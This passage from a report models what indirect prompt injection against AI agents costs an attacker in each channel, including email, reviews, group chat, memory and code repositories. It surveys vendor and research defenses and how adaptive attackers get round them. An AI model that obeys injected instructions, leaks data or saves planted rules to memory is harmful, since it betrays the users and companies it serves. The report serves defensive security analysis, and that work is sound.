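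Searching for known phrases also biases the sample toward crude attacks. In the Common Crawl study, 99% of the payloads told the model to abandon its task, but the researchers had found them by searching for phrases of that kind. The search would probably have missed a web page worded like the EchoLeak email, as an ordinary request to a person. An attacker with a working method also has good reason to avoid wording that a simple search can find.

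For these reasons, the counts can't show which channel attackers prefer. They are more useful for following one channel over time. Google repeated its scan on several editions of the same archive, so the 32% rise can't come from web pages being easier to search than mailboxes, although the archive's contents change from month to month.

A mail provider could supply much of the missing data by publishing the share of incoming messages that contain hidden instructions. At the resume detector's price of about $0.0001 per file, scanning a million emails would cost about $100. Sorting the results would be harder, because many ordinary marketing emails also contain hidden text, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox.

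## How do defences change what each channel costs?

A defense can change any term in the cost formula. In the bulk email example from the start of the report, each email costs one cent, agents read 20% of the emails, and 1% of the agents that read one obey it. Once the attacker has written the payload, each further success costs $5 and is worth $50. The table shows what happens when a defense changes one of these values. The sizes of the changes are invented.

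| Defense | Term it changes | Change | Cost of each further success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender checks, moderation, account limits | Cost per target (c) | 1 cent to 3 cents | $15 |
| Filters and source restrictions | Read rate (r) | 20% to 5% | $20 |
| Model training and classifiers | Attack success rate (q) | 1% to 0.1% | $50 |
| Confirmation steps | Attack success rate (q) | 1% to 0.5% | $10 |
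| Limited permissions | Value of a success (v) | $50 to $4 | $5, so the attacker loses $1 each time |

If the defences fail independently, their effects multiply, and the filter and the training in this table would together raise the cost to $200. The cost would rise less if payloads that get past the filter also tend to get past the model.

### Making text harder to place

Mail servers can use a standard called DMARC to check that a message comes from the domain in its sender's address. This makes it harder for an outsider to pose as the buyer's colleague, but the outsider can still write from their own address. Platforms can also make new accounts wait before posting, limit how much they post, or have moderators review their posts. None of the research here measures how much these steps reduce injection.

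Sender restrictions mainly affect attackers who work in bulk. If a mail provider closes an account after 100 emails and a new account costs $1, each email costs a cent more, which doubles c in the example. An attacker who sends one careful email pays only the $1. The restrictions also affect honest newcomers, since a new supplier is an unknown sender too.

### Keeping text away from the agent

Nearly all the payloads in the Common Crawl study were hidden from people viewing the page, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* suggests treating hidden text as a warning sign. A filter that removed hidden text would have stopped most of those payloads. But an attacker can avoid such a filter with no extra work by putting the text in plain view, and ordinary pages and emails contain harmless hidden text that an agent may need.

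Google's Chrome browser restricts sources instead. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which a separate check decides which websites are relevant to the user's task. The agent can read only those sites, and can click or type on only some of them. If a page contains an advertisement from an unrelated site, the agent doesn't see it. Chrome started with a simpler version that keeps a single list of sites for both reading and acting.

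This defence makes advertisements a poor way to deliver a payload, but it does little to stop payloads in customer reviews. A review on a shop's own page comes from the same site as the product description, so the agent still receives it. Google's automated testing prioritises user posts and advertisements because both can reach many people.

### Google's defenses for mail and documents

Gavish, writing for Google's security team in April 2026, describes how the company protects Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Some defenses are fixed rules that make web addresses safe, restrict which tools the assistant can use in sequence, and require the user to confirm certain actions. The rule on web addresses targets the method EchoLeak and GeminiJack used to send data out. Other defenses rely on models: classifiers that detect injections, language models with special instructions,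 and training that makes Gemini itself more resistant.

Google can change a fixed rule faster than it can retrain a model. It can also block text that matches a known attack while it prepares a more general defense. A quick fix reduces N, the number of tasks in which an attacker can use a payload. In the bulk email example, an attacker who sends 10,000 emails pays $15 per success. If Google blocks the payload after 1,000 emails, the attacker gets two successes for $210, or $105 each.

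The attacker could reword the payload, but Google prepares for that by generating variations of each new attack and training its defenses on them. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each improvement. Gavish reports that training has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he gives no figures, so nobody outside Google can check either claim.

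None of these defenses makes it more expensive for an attacker to email the buyer a payload or share a document containing one. Google relies on stopping the payload after it arrives.

### A browser agent

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the protections for an agent that works in the user's browser. Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks, including ones that worked on earlier models. Detectors called *probes* scan the content of each page and email and warn Claude if they find a likely injection. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

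Anthropic's tests suggest that the early probes reduced attack success much less than improvements in the models did. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without probes and 16.7% with those available in November 2025. Only 3.8% succeeded against the later Opus 5 without added safeguards, and none did with the current probes and classifier.

These rates exclude attacks the model never saw, so they measure q without r. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the newer models because of how it went about its tasks. This lower read rate partly offset its higher attack success rate.

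Anthropic doesn't report how often the safeguards block legitimate browser work. Companies can also limit the agent to approved domains, which reduces the read rate further but stops employees from using it on other sites.

In Google's browser agent, a second model does a similar check on actions. It sees only a summary of the proposed action, not the page's text, so a payload on the page can't reach it directly. Google also pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through the agent's security boundaries, so someone who finds a flaw can legally earn money from it.

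Training a model to resist injections can make it worse at handling legitimate text. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested several defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Without a defense, the model followed injected instructions 49.1% of the time and ignored material it should have processed 7.7% of the time. With a training method called SecAlign, it followed injected instructions only 0.7% of the time but ignored legitimate material 26.1% of the time. With another method, DefensiveTokens, the rates were 1.9% and 53.7%. An assistant with this problem might leave a supplier's delivery instructions out of a summary because they look like a command.

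Adaptive attackers have also defeated published defenses: OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, consistently got past GPT-5.5's, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

### Asking the user

A confirmation step stops an attack only if the user notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

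The testers rejected only 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% of the commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If these rates applied to the bulk email example, human confirmation would raise the cost of each further success from $5 to only $5.79. The classifier would raise it to about $45, and the attacker would have to send 200,000 emails instead of 2,200 to break even. The comparison may understate how well human confirmation works, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agent work without interruption.

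People seem to pay more attention when the question is less routine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though they may be objecting to the quality of the plan rather than to a danger. Business customers who use the classifier instead of manual approval submit about 25% more code changes. The classifier may not have caused this difference, since the most active programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

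### Limiting what a success is worth

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting for a small number of users who face advanced threats. The setting limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that a planted instruction can't make it send private data to an attacker's server through a live request. OpenAI states that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and may affect its answers.

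Lockdown Mode therefore leaves c and r largely unchanged, but makes it harder for an attacker to profit from stealing data. An attacker who wants ChatGPT to recommend a product can still profit. The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, limits images, and may leave search results out of date. That trade-off may suit a journalist with confidential sources, but it would remove much of the buyer's reason for having an assistant.

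### Information-flow control

Instead of trying to recognize a malicious instruction, a system can restrict what any text from an untrusted source can make the agent do. This approach is called *information-flow control*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version developed at Microsoft, which works as follows:

1. The system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted when a tool retrieves it, and records who may read it.
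2. It passes the labels on to anything the model produces from the data. If the model reads one trusted and one untrusted document, its output is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol the other, only Bob may read the result.
3. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary program code compares the labels with the rules for that tool. The rules may require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to act, or that every recipient has permission to read the data.
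4. If the action breaks a rule, the system blocks it or asks the user.

In its simplest form, this defence blocks a lot of legitimate work. Suppose the buyer asks her assistant to summarize a supplier's emails and send the summary to two colleagues. Because the emails come from outside, the assistant can no longer send anything once it has read them.

A *dual-LLM* design avoids this by using two models. The planning model receives the buyer's request but not the emails. It plans to fetch the emails, have a second model summarize them, and send the summary to the two colleagues. The second model reads the emails but has no tools. An instruction in an email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

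Some tasks depend on what the emails say. When the buyer wants a meeting in her calendar only if the supplier has proposed one, the planning model's next step depends on whether there is a proposal. Costa and colleagues restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no", which is too short to contain an instruction.

The FIDES system stopped every attack in AgentDojo that would have broken its rules, while 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them. All the agents used GPT-4o.

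| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of these failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid if the file is untrusted. FIDES completed more tasks with the stronger model o1, including 68% of the travel tasks.

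The perfect security result depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. But a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will put their payloads.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that judging these systems by task completion alone undervalues them, because they also reduce how often an agent needs human approval. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to approve a source, so if an email lists ten things to do, the user can mark the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. Users may answer more carefully when they are asked less often, but approving an email also labels any hidden text in it as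 trusted.

Information-flow control doesn't guarantee that the agent's answers are correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a payload that makes the second model copy private notes into a reply, which the planning model then sends. A rule restricting who may read the notes could block the reply, but no such rule would catch a false summary.

Labels also can't distinguish good from bad information within one source. In AgentLure's bill example, the supplier's account number and the attacker's have the same label. Liang and colleagues try to solve this by tracing each detail of an action to the exact place it came from. If the trace is inconclusive, a language model approves the action, blocks it or asks the user. Their agent still completed 97.5% of AgentLure's tasks when nobody attacked it.

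### Nine ways to get around a defense

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, and each dimension affects which defences work. An attacker can use the same dimensions to choose a payload that a particular defence handles badly.

| Dimension | Categories | Defense that the second category can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | Restrictions on untrusted sources |
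| Fragmentation | One payload or several | Filters that check each text separately |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | A person checking the source |
| Interpretability | Readable or encoded | Filters and people that can't decode the text |
| Conditionality | Always active or only under a condition | Trial runs that don't meet the condition |
| Agent's state | Left alone or changed for later tasks | Removing the original payload |
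| Relation to the task | Off topic or on topic | Plans that exclude unrelated actions |
| Intended effect | Changes actions or only their content | Checks on which tools the agent uses |
| User's task | Disrupted or completed | Checks that the task was done |

In the test of 40 altered AgentDojo attacks described earlier, a language model made each attack conditional, on topic and aimed only at content. Seven worked on an undefended agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. With CaMeL, a dual-LLM defense, one worked, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, three worked and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. With only 40 cases, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, but the difference in task completion is much too large to be.

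Rewriting a payload adds a little to the attacker's fixed cost (F). Getting a payload labelled as trusted may cost much more, but information-flow control gives attackers a reason to pay for it. Suppose an attacker sends a message to 200 employees, agents read it in 20% of tasks, and 1% of those agents leak files worth $5,000. The expected return is $2,000. If the company's assistant treats all senders alike, a hijacked employee account brings the attacker no more than an outside one. If the company then blocks sensitive actions based on outside mail, the outside account earns nothing, so it becomes worth paying up to $2,000 for a hijacked one. An attacker could also break into a trusted website, but nobody has measured what that costs.

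### Where labels fail

An *insider* already has a trusted label. A dishonest colleague can email the buyer a payload without hijacking an account, and mainly risks being identified. Chang and colleagues note that labels alone can't handle this case, so the company still needs a classifier to judge what the message asks for.

A company may also *mislabel a source*. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could base labels on senders' addresses, which DMARC can authenticate. But DMARC shows only which domain sent the email, so a message from a hijacked account passes the check. A shared spreadsheet may have a trustworthy owner but also be open to edits by an outside supplier. A label can instead list everyone who could have written the data, so that the system trusts the spreadsheet only if it trusts all of them. This closes an easy route for attackers, but it makes many useful documents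 untrusted.

*Text saved to memory* can lose its label. For example, an outsider's document led Copilot to store a malicious instruction that could later pass as trusted. Chang and colleagues say a defense against this also has to control what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses what it has stored. The defense could store the original label with the text, but then anything the agent learned from outside mail would restrict what it could do later.

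### Moving to the next cheapest channel

When a defence makes one channel more expensive, attackers may switch to another, which criminologists call *displacement*. Suppose a successful attack costs $15 by email, $25 through a shared document and $40 through a web page, and a new mail filter raises the cost of email attacks to $60. An attacker who can use all three channels will switch to documents, so the filter raises the attacker's cost by only $10. That makes the attack unprofitable if a success is worth $20 to the attacker, but attacks will continue if it is worth $50.

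No study appears to measure displacement between channels in attacks on agents. The idea that it will happen is inferred from other kinds of crime and from the cost formula. The closest evidence comes from *What Victims Take Away* (2026), which studied players who attacked each other with prompt injections and could see the attacks used against them. The players mainly reused attacks that had succeeded, and those who did so had usually been attackers already. This suggests that attackers copy what works, but the players were choosing between texts, not channels.

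Attackers may also find a new method within the same channel. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the ReLeak researchers found three other ways to get data out of Copilot, and all three began with an email. But they were looking for flaws to report, so their choice of email is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

An attacker could get around a mail filter by switching to documents or web pages, but a limit on what the agent can do applies whichever channel the payload comes through. To avoid that limit, the attacker would have to find a different victim or a different kind of attack. Information-flow control covers every untrusted channel, so it would push attackers toward trusted sources. Chang and colleagues describe this shift as possible, but don't report that any attacker has made it to get around such a system.

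## Which channels matter most for which agents?

Anyone can send an email, while breaking into a trusted website is expensive. It therefore seems to follow that companies should guard mail and shared documents first. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers choose the channel with the lowest cost per success.
2. On the web, agents act mainly on pages that their owners or developers trust.
3. Controlling a trusted page is expensive.
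4. Emailing a payload or sharing a document costs almost nothing, and assistants read what arrives.

The last premise is well supported, but attackers can also easily reach agents through channels other than mail and documents. *Conartist* (2026), which tests computer-using agents against multi-step injections, lists what an attacker does in each channel: send an email, publish a page that a search will find, post a review on a hotel listing, submit a record through an application's own form, or edit a file in a shared folder. Of these, only editing the file requires access that an outsider may lack.

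The closest thing to a published ranking comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They studied personal agents such as OpenClaw, which wake at regular intervals to check mail, chats and feeds while the user is away. They rated six channels as follows:

| Channel | How often the agent meets its content | Possible harm | Attacker's cost | Delivery |
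|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | High | Critical | Low | Push |
| Slack or Discord | High | Critical | Low | Push |
| Social platforms | High | Medium | Low | Pull |
| News feeds | Medium | Medium | Medium | Pull |
| GitHub issues and pull requests | Medium | High | Low | Push |
| Calendar invitations | Low | Medium | Low | Push |

These are worst-case judgments, not measurements, and they concern false information rather than injected instructions. Five of the six channels have the same low cost, so they can't be ranked by cost. Zhang and colleagues consider social platforms the most scalable, because a post reaches many agents and users seldom review what their agents read there. Email and chat rank higher only on possible harm.

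### The same payloads in three channels

Regardless of attacker cost, an agent might be more willing to obey an email than a web page. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) comes close to the controlled comparison of channels suggested earlier. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working test accounts for mail, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacks had five goals, such as sending out wallet files or switching off the firewall. The researchers wrote each goal in ten ways and placed each of the 50 payloads in an email, a to-do file on the machine and a public tutorial page. They also tested group chat messages and links to code repositories, but with other forms of attack.

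| Channel | Cases per model | Range across five models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% to 100% | 90% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% to 50% | 25% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% | 9% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% to 20% | 4% |

The order of the last three rows fits the argument for mail and documents. However, all the successful web page attacks were against one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed instructions on the page more often than those in email. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions in one email and none in the other two channels. A to-do file also normally consists of instructions, so the agent had more reason to follow it than a budget or a contract. Zhao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and the developers of all five models have since released newer models.

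Group chat worked every time because OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model in the same role as the user's own requests, while it marked emails and web pages as tool results. A stranger who could not message the agent privately could still command it from inside a shared group. A developer could change this, so the result is weak evidence about chat in other products. But in the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, an attacker already in the group had a free channel that was better than email.

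### A worked comparison

In the following example, all numbers are invented and three channels have the same exposure, N = 10,000 tasks. The trusted page is one the attacker has to break into.

| | Ordinary web page | Email | Trusted web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F) | $200 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Cost per target (c) | $0 | $0.01 | $0 |
| Total spending | $200 | $150 | $5,000 |
| Read rate (r) | 0.1% | 30% | 5% |
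| Attack success rate (q) | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Expected successes | 0.1 | 30 | 15 |
| Cost per success | $2,000 | $5 | about $333 |

Email is easily the attacker's best channel, mainly because agents read it 300 times as often as the ordinary page. Attacks through the trusted page succeed more often because the agent places fewer restrictions on it, but not often enough to make up for the cost of the break-in.

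If the company installs a filter that cuts the read rate for email from 30% to 0.1%, the attacker still spends $150 but can expect only 0.1 successes. The cost per success rises to $1,500, and the trusted page becomes the cheapest channel. A filter that cuts the read rate only to 3% raises email's cost per success to just $50. Email stays cheaper than the trusted page until its read rate falls below 0.45%, so the filter has to stop more than 98% of the payloads that agents would have read.

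The $50 fixed cost for email is plausible. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, reports that an attacker whose attempts could each build on the last spent an average of $5.92 to find a working payload before the training and $34.90 after it. The medians were $2.56 and $13.20, and the number of queries to the target model rose from 109 to 227. These figures leave out attacks that never succeeded, so an attacker should expect to pay more. Even so, adding the $29 difference to the fixed cost would raise the cost per success by email only from $5 to about $6. The training also made attacks succeed less often, which would matter more to a bulk sender.

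### Free posts on trusted sites

The trusted page in the example is expensive because the attacker has to break into it. If the site accepts reviews, the attacker may be able to put the payload on the same page for just the $50 it costs to write. With the read rate and success rate unchanged, each success would then cost $3.33, which is less than email. If the agent obeys reviews only as often as it obeys email, each success costs $10. The argument for email therefore depends on whether the agent distinguishes text written by a page's owner from text written by its visitors.

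*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that if an agent visits only trusted domains, user posts are an attacker's only way in. It proposes labeling parts of the screen instead of whole sites. The page's content is initially hidden from the planning model, and the system uncovers only the parts that its rules mark as trusted. If the system wrongly leaves a harmless button hidden, the agent becomes less useful. Under this design, posts would no longer inherit the site's trust, so an attacker would have to break into the site to get content labeled as trusted. But some tasks require reading reviews, so the system also needs a controlled way to pass information from them to the planner.

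Without such a design, posts can be very effective, as the StakeBench results showed. *Who Pays the Price?* found that attacks that harmed other sellers were the most likely to succeed, so a dishonest seller has an easy way to hurt a competitor. Every indirect attack aimed at a user or seller also harmed the shopping platform in some way, for example by getting around its rules on who may do what. The platform therefore has its own reason to moderate posts, which would make attacks harder to carry out.

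An attacker can also make a post more convincing with extra accounts. Zhang and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false claims there about software, investments and research papers. Agents repeated or acted on the claims in up to 61% of trials. Agreement in the comments mattered more than whether the post came from a moderator, and opening several accounts to fake that agreement is much easier than becoming a moderator. The claims contained no instructions, and the agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

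### Pages that many agents read

An agent that browses the open web may have no list of trusted sites, so an attacker can reach it through any page it opens. The difficulty is getting the agent to open the page and then follow the attacker's instructions on it.

A large enough audience can make up for low rates. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that the reach of an indirect attack doesn't depend on the attacker's effort, because one poisoned resource reaches every system that takes it in. In the worked example, each success by email costs at least $3.33, however many emails the attacker sends. The ordinary page becomes cheaper than email at about 6 million tasks, about 6,000 of which lead an agent to read it. The trusted page becomes cheaper than email at about 1 million tasks, with about 50,000 readings.

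Few attackers can attract 6,000 agents to a new site, but a product page on a large marketplace or a post in a popular news feed might get that many readers. For opportunistic attackers, the web therefore matters most where they can add text to pages that already have a large audience. For example, a review on a popular product is free to post, and the attacker doesn't have to break into a site or attract visitors to it.

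### Opportunistic and targeted attackers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who seek breadth from those who seek depth. Someone who sends ordinary phishing emails wants many victims and doesn't care who they are. A spear phisher studies one person, such as a bank executive, and writes for that person alone. An opportunistic attacker can drop any target that takes too much effort, but a targeted attacker can't switch to someone else, because only the chosen person holds the secret.

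Suppose an attacker wants the files of one named person, the buyer from the earlier examples. The attacker tries each route once (N = 1). This time the attacker knows which trusted page her assistant consults, so the read rate for that page is 60%. These numbers are again invented.

| Route to the buyer | Spending | Chance of success (r·q) | Cost per success | Net gain if her files are worth $10,000 | Net gain if they are worth $1 million |
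|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | $50 | 0.3% | $16,700 | −$20 | $2,950 |
| Email from a supplier's hijacked account | $2,000 | 4% | $50,000 | −$1,600 | $38,000 |
| Trusted page that her assistant often reads | $5,000 | 1.8% | $278,000 | −$4,820 | $13,000 |
| Ordinary web page | $200 | 0.001% | $20 million | −$200 | −$190 |

Ordinary email has the lowest cost per success, whatever the files are worth. But when the files are worth $1 million, it earns the thief much less than the hijacked account or the trusted page, because its chance of success is so small. The hijacked account earns more than ordinary email once the files are worth more than about $53,000, and the trusted page does so at $330,000. If the files are worth only $10,000, none of the routes is profitable.

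Sending more ordinary emails would probably add little, because repeated tries against one assistant aren't independent and each one risks a report.

A government may be willing to lose money on an attack. Carlini and colleagues model only criminals who want money, and note that other attackers want trade secrets or an advantage over a rival state. An intelligence service that needs one particular document would choose the channel most likely to succeed without being noticed, and might use several. A company that expects such an attacker can't rely on the high price of breaking into a trusted site to deter it.

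The lowest cost per success isn't always the most profitable choice, even for an opportunistic attacker. Suppose a language model can tailor each of the 10,000 emails in the worked example to its recipient for five cents. If this raises the read rate to 50% and the success rate to 2%, the attacker gets 100 successes for $650. Each success costs $6.50, compared with $5 for untailored emails. But if a success is worth $50, the tailored emails bring in $4,350 after costs, compared with $1,350 for the untailored ones. The extra cost is worthwhile because the attacker has a limited number of addresses and tailoring gets more successes from them.

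Carlini and colleagues expect language models to bring this change to crime in general. Tailored attacks used to take so much human work that ordinary people rarely had to worry about them. A model can tailor attacks to many victims at once and search what it steals from each for the most valuable item. If they are right, more people will face tailored attacks, which once made sense only against targets such as banks.

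### Memory makes one success worth more

EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's context when a user's question led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. This limit doesn't apply to agents that keep memory between sessions. An attacker can use the payload to instruct such an agent to save a rule that takes effect when the user later mentions something worth stealing.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on a simulated email assistant. The assistant read one malicious email, then went through up to 100 ordinary sessions with its user. The user then asked for help with a sensitive subject, such as taxes or a health problem, and gave personal details. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed all those details to the attacker.

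After 100 sessions, the attack on an assistant running Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. Without memory, it succeeded 5% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, the rates were 15% to 85% with memory and zero without. The researchers didn't tune any emails to the larger GPT-5, but those tuned to GPT-5-mini still worked on it up to 70% of the time. The success rate did not fall steadily as the number of ordinary sessions grew.

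These rates apply to a well-prepared attacker who knows the assistant's standing instructions and how its memory works. An automated search wrote the emails, trying eight variations in each of up to 40 rounds on a copy of the assistant. A bulk sender could do this preparation once and use it against many victims who use the same product. The results also varied a lot from run to run. In 20 repeats on an assistant that kept its conversation history as memory, 14 reached a 100% success rate and the others did much worse.

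Suppose email costs $5 per success, as in the worked example, and a single leak is worth $4 to the attacker. Without memory, each success loses the attacker $1. But suppose a success saves a rule in the agent's memory, the user discusses a sensitive subject 12 times over the next year, and the rule causes a leak in 80% of those conversations. The same $5 brings in $38.40. This assumes nobody finds the rule during that year. The number of repeated leaks is also a guess, because Das and colleagues tested only one sensitive conversation at a time.

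An agent may also treat a saved rule as trusted guidance when it reads the rule later, as in the Copilot memory attack described earlier. In the worked example, the attacker could then use a one-cent email to gain the kind of trust that a $5,000 break-in was meant to provide.

How often an agent saves such material depends partly on what its user asks for. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents never saved the false claims they had read if nobody asked them to save anything. They saved the claims 27% of the time after a casual hint to note down anything interesting, and 91% of the time when the user asked for a review of the whole session. The user did not know that the session included posts the agent had read in the background. The experiments used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and its developers have since proposed changing how it keeps background activity.

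An assistant can avoid much of the danger by saving to memory only what its user writes. Das and colleagues could apply this defense to three types of memory, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro to between 5% and 10%. But the assistant then had trouble recalling its own earlier suggestions, so a user who had worked out a plan with it might have to start again.

### Four kinds of agent

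Chang and colleagues argue that developers need to match their defenses to what an agent does, because an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and keeps a long-term memory faces different attacks than a tool that summarizes one document. The table applies the same idea to the choice of channel. The last column describes the evidence that an attack through each channel can work, separately from evidence that criminals use it.

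| Agent | Cheapest entry | Main obstacle | Likely payoff | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | An email, at about a cent | Spam filters, model training and limits on sending data out | Private mail and files, and later conversations if the assistant has memory | Strong for flaws in real products, weak for criminal use |
| Open-web browser agent | A free review or comment, or a new site for about $20 a year | Getting the text read | Small payments, steered purchases and false recommendations | Strong for attempts, moderate for success in tests, weak for real losses |
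| Coding agent | A free issue on a public project, or a README in the attacker's own repository | Reaching an agent with useful privileges, and permission prompts | Passwords, publishing keys and control of a computer | Strong for demonstrations, with one real incident of uncertain origin |
| Company-document search | A support ticket or a shared document | Matching what employees ask, and getting data out | Confidential files from many employees' searches | Moderate, from laboratory tests and a few product flaws |

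The argument from low attacker cost is strongest for the mail assistant, because strangers can write to it, it reads much of what they send, and it can reach valuable data. A company that connects the same assistant to group chats should check whether the software treats other members' messages as the user's own. If it does, group chat is the more dangerous channel, and a filter on incoming mail doesn't protect it.

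For a browser agent, email matters only if the agent opens webmail. Its developers gain more from defending against injections in user posts on popular sites, where an attacker can post for free and reach an existing audience. New sites matter less, except when the agent searches for something obscure. An agent that can buy things is also a better target than one that can only recommend them.

Attackers have an unusual advantage against coding agents, because files in a code project often contain legitimate instructions. In an example from *SecPO*, a user asked an agent to repair a Python environment. The project's README listed a further requirement for passing the tests, a new file that used a weak method of scrambling data. Even the model trained to resist injection made the repair, then created the file and ran it. The user got what she asked for, so she would have had little reason to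 look further.

Links to repositories were also dangerous in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, although four cases per model are too few for a reliable rate. The harmful behavior was in the repository's code, so the attack worked once the agent ran it. The researchers then added a filter and a set of rules that checked each action before the agent took it. With these defenses, no attack on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded through any channel. Of 899 actions in ordinary tasks, the rules sent eight to a person for review and blocked one. The researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources these attacks targeted, so other attacks might get through. For an agent with a command line, such rules are probably a better use of effort than guarding any single channel, because attackers have enough to gain that they will try several.

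Company-document search is less safe than it looks, because employees think of its contents as internal, but outsiders can sometimes add to them without an invitation to share a file. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket that feeds a company's knowledge base. The ticket can contain instructions that human reviewers don't see. As with a shared document, one free ticket can reach every employee whose question retrieves it.

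The attacker still has to guess what those employees will ask, or cover many topics at once, as the EchoLeak email did by repeating its instructions under different headings. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* calls this "RAG spraying". If the search splits the text into passages, each passage can match a different question and still contain the payload. The same method should work in a long support ticket. A company can counter it by excluding tickets from the search results of staff who don't handle them.
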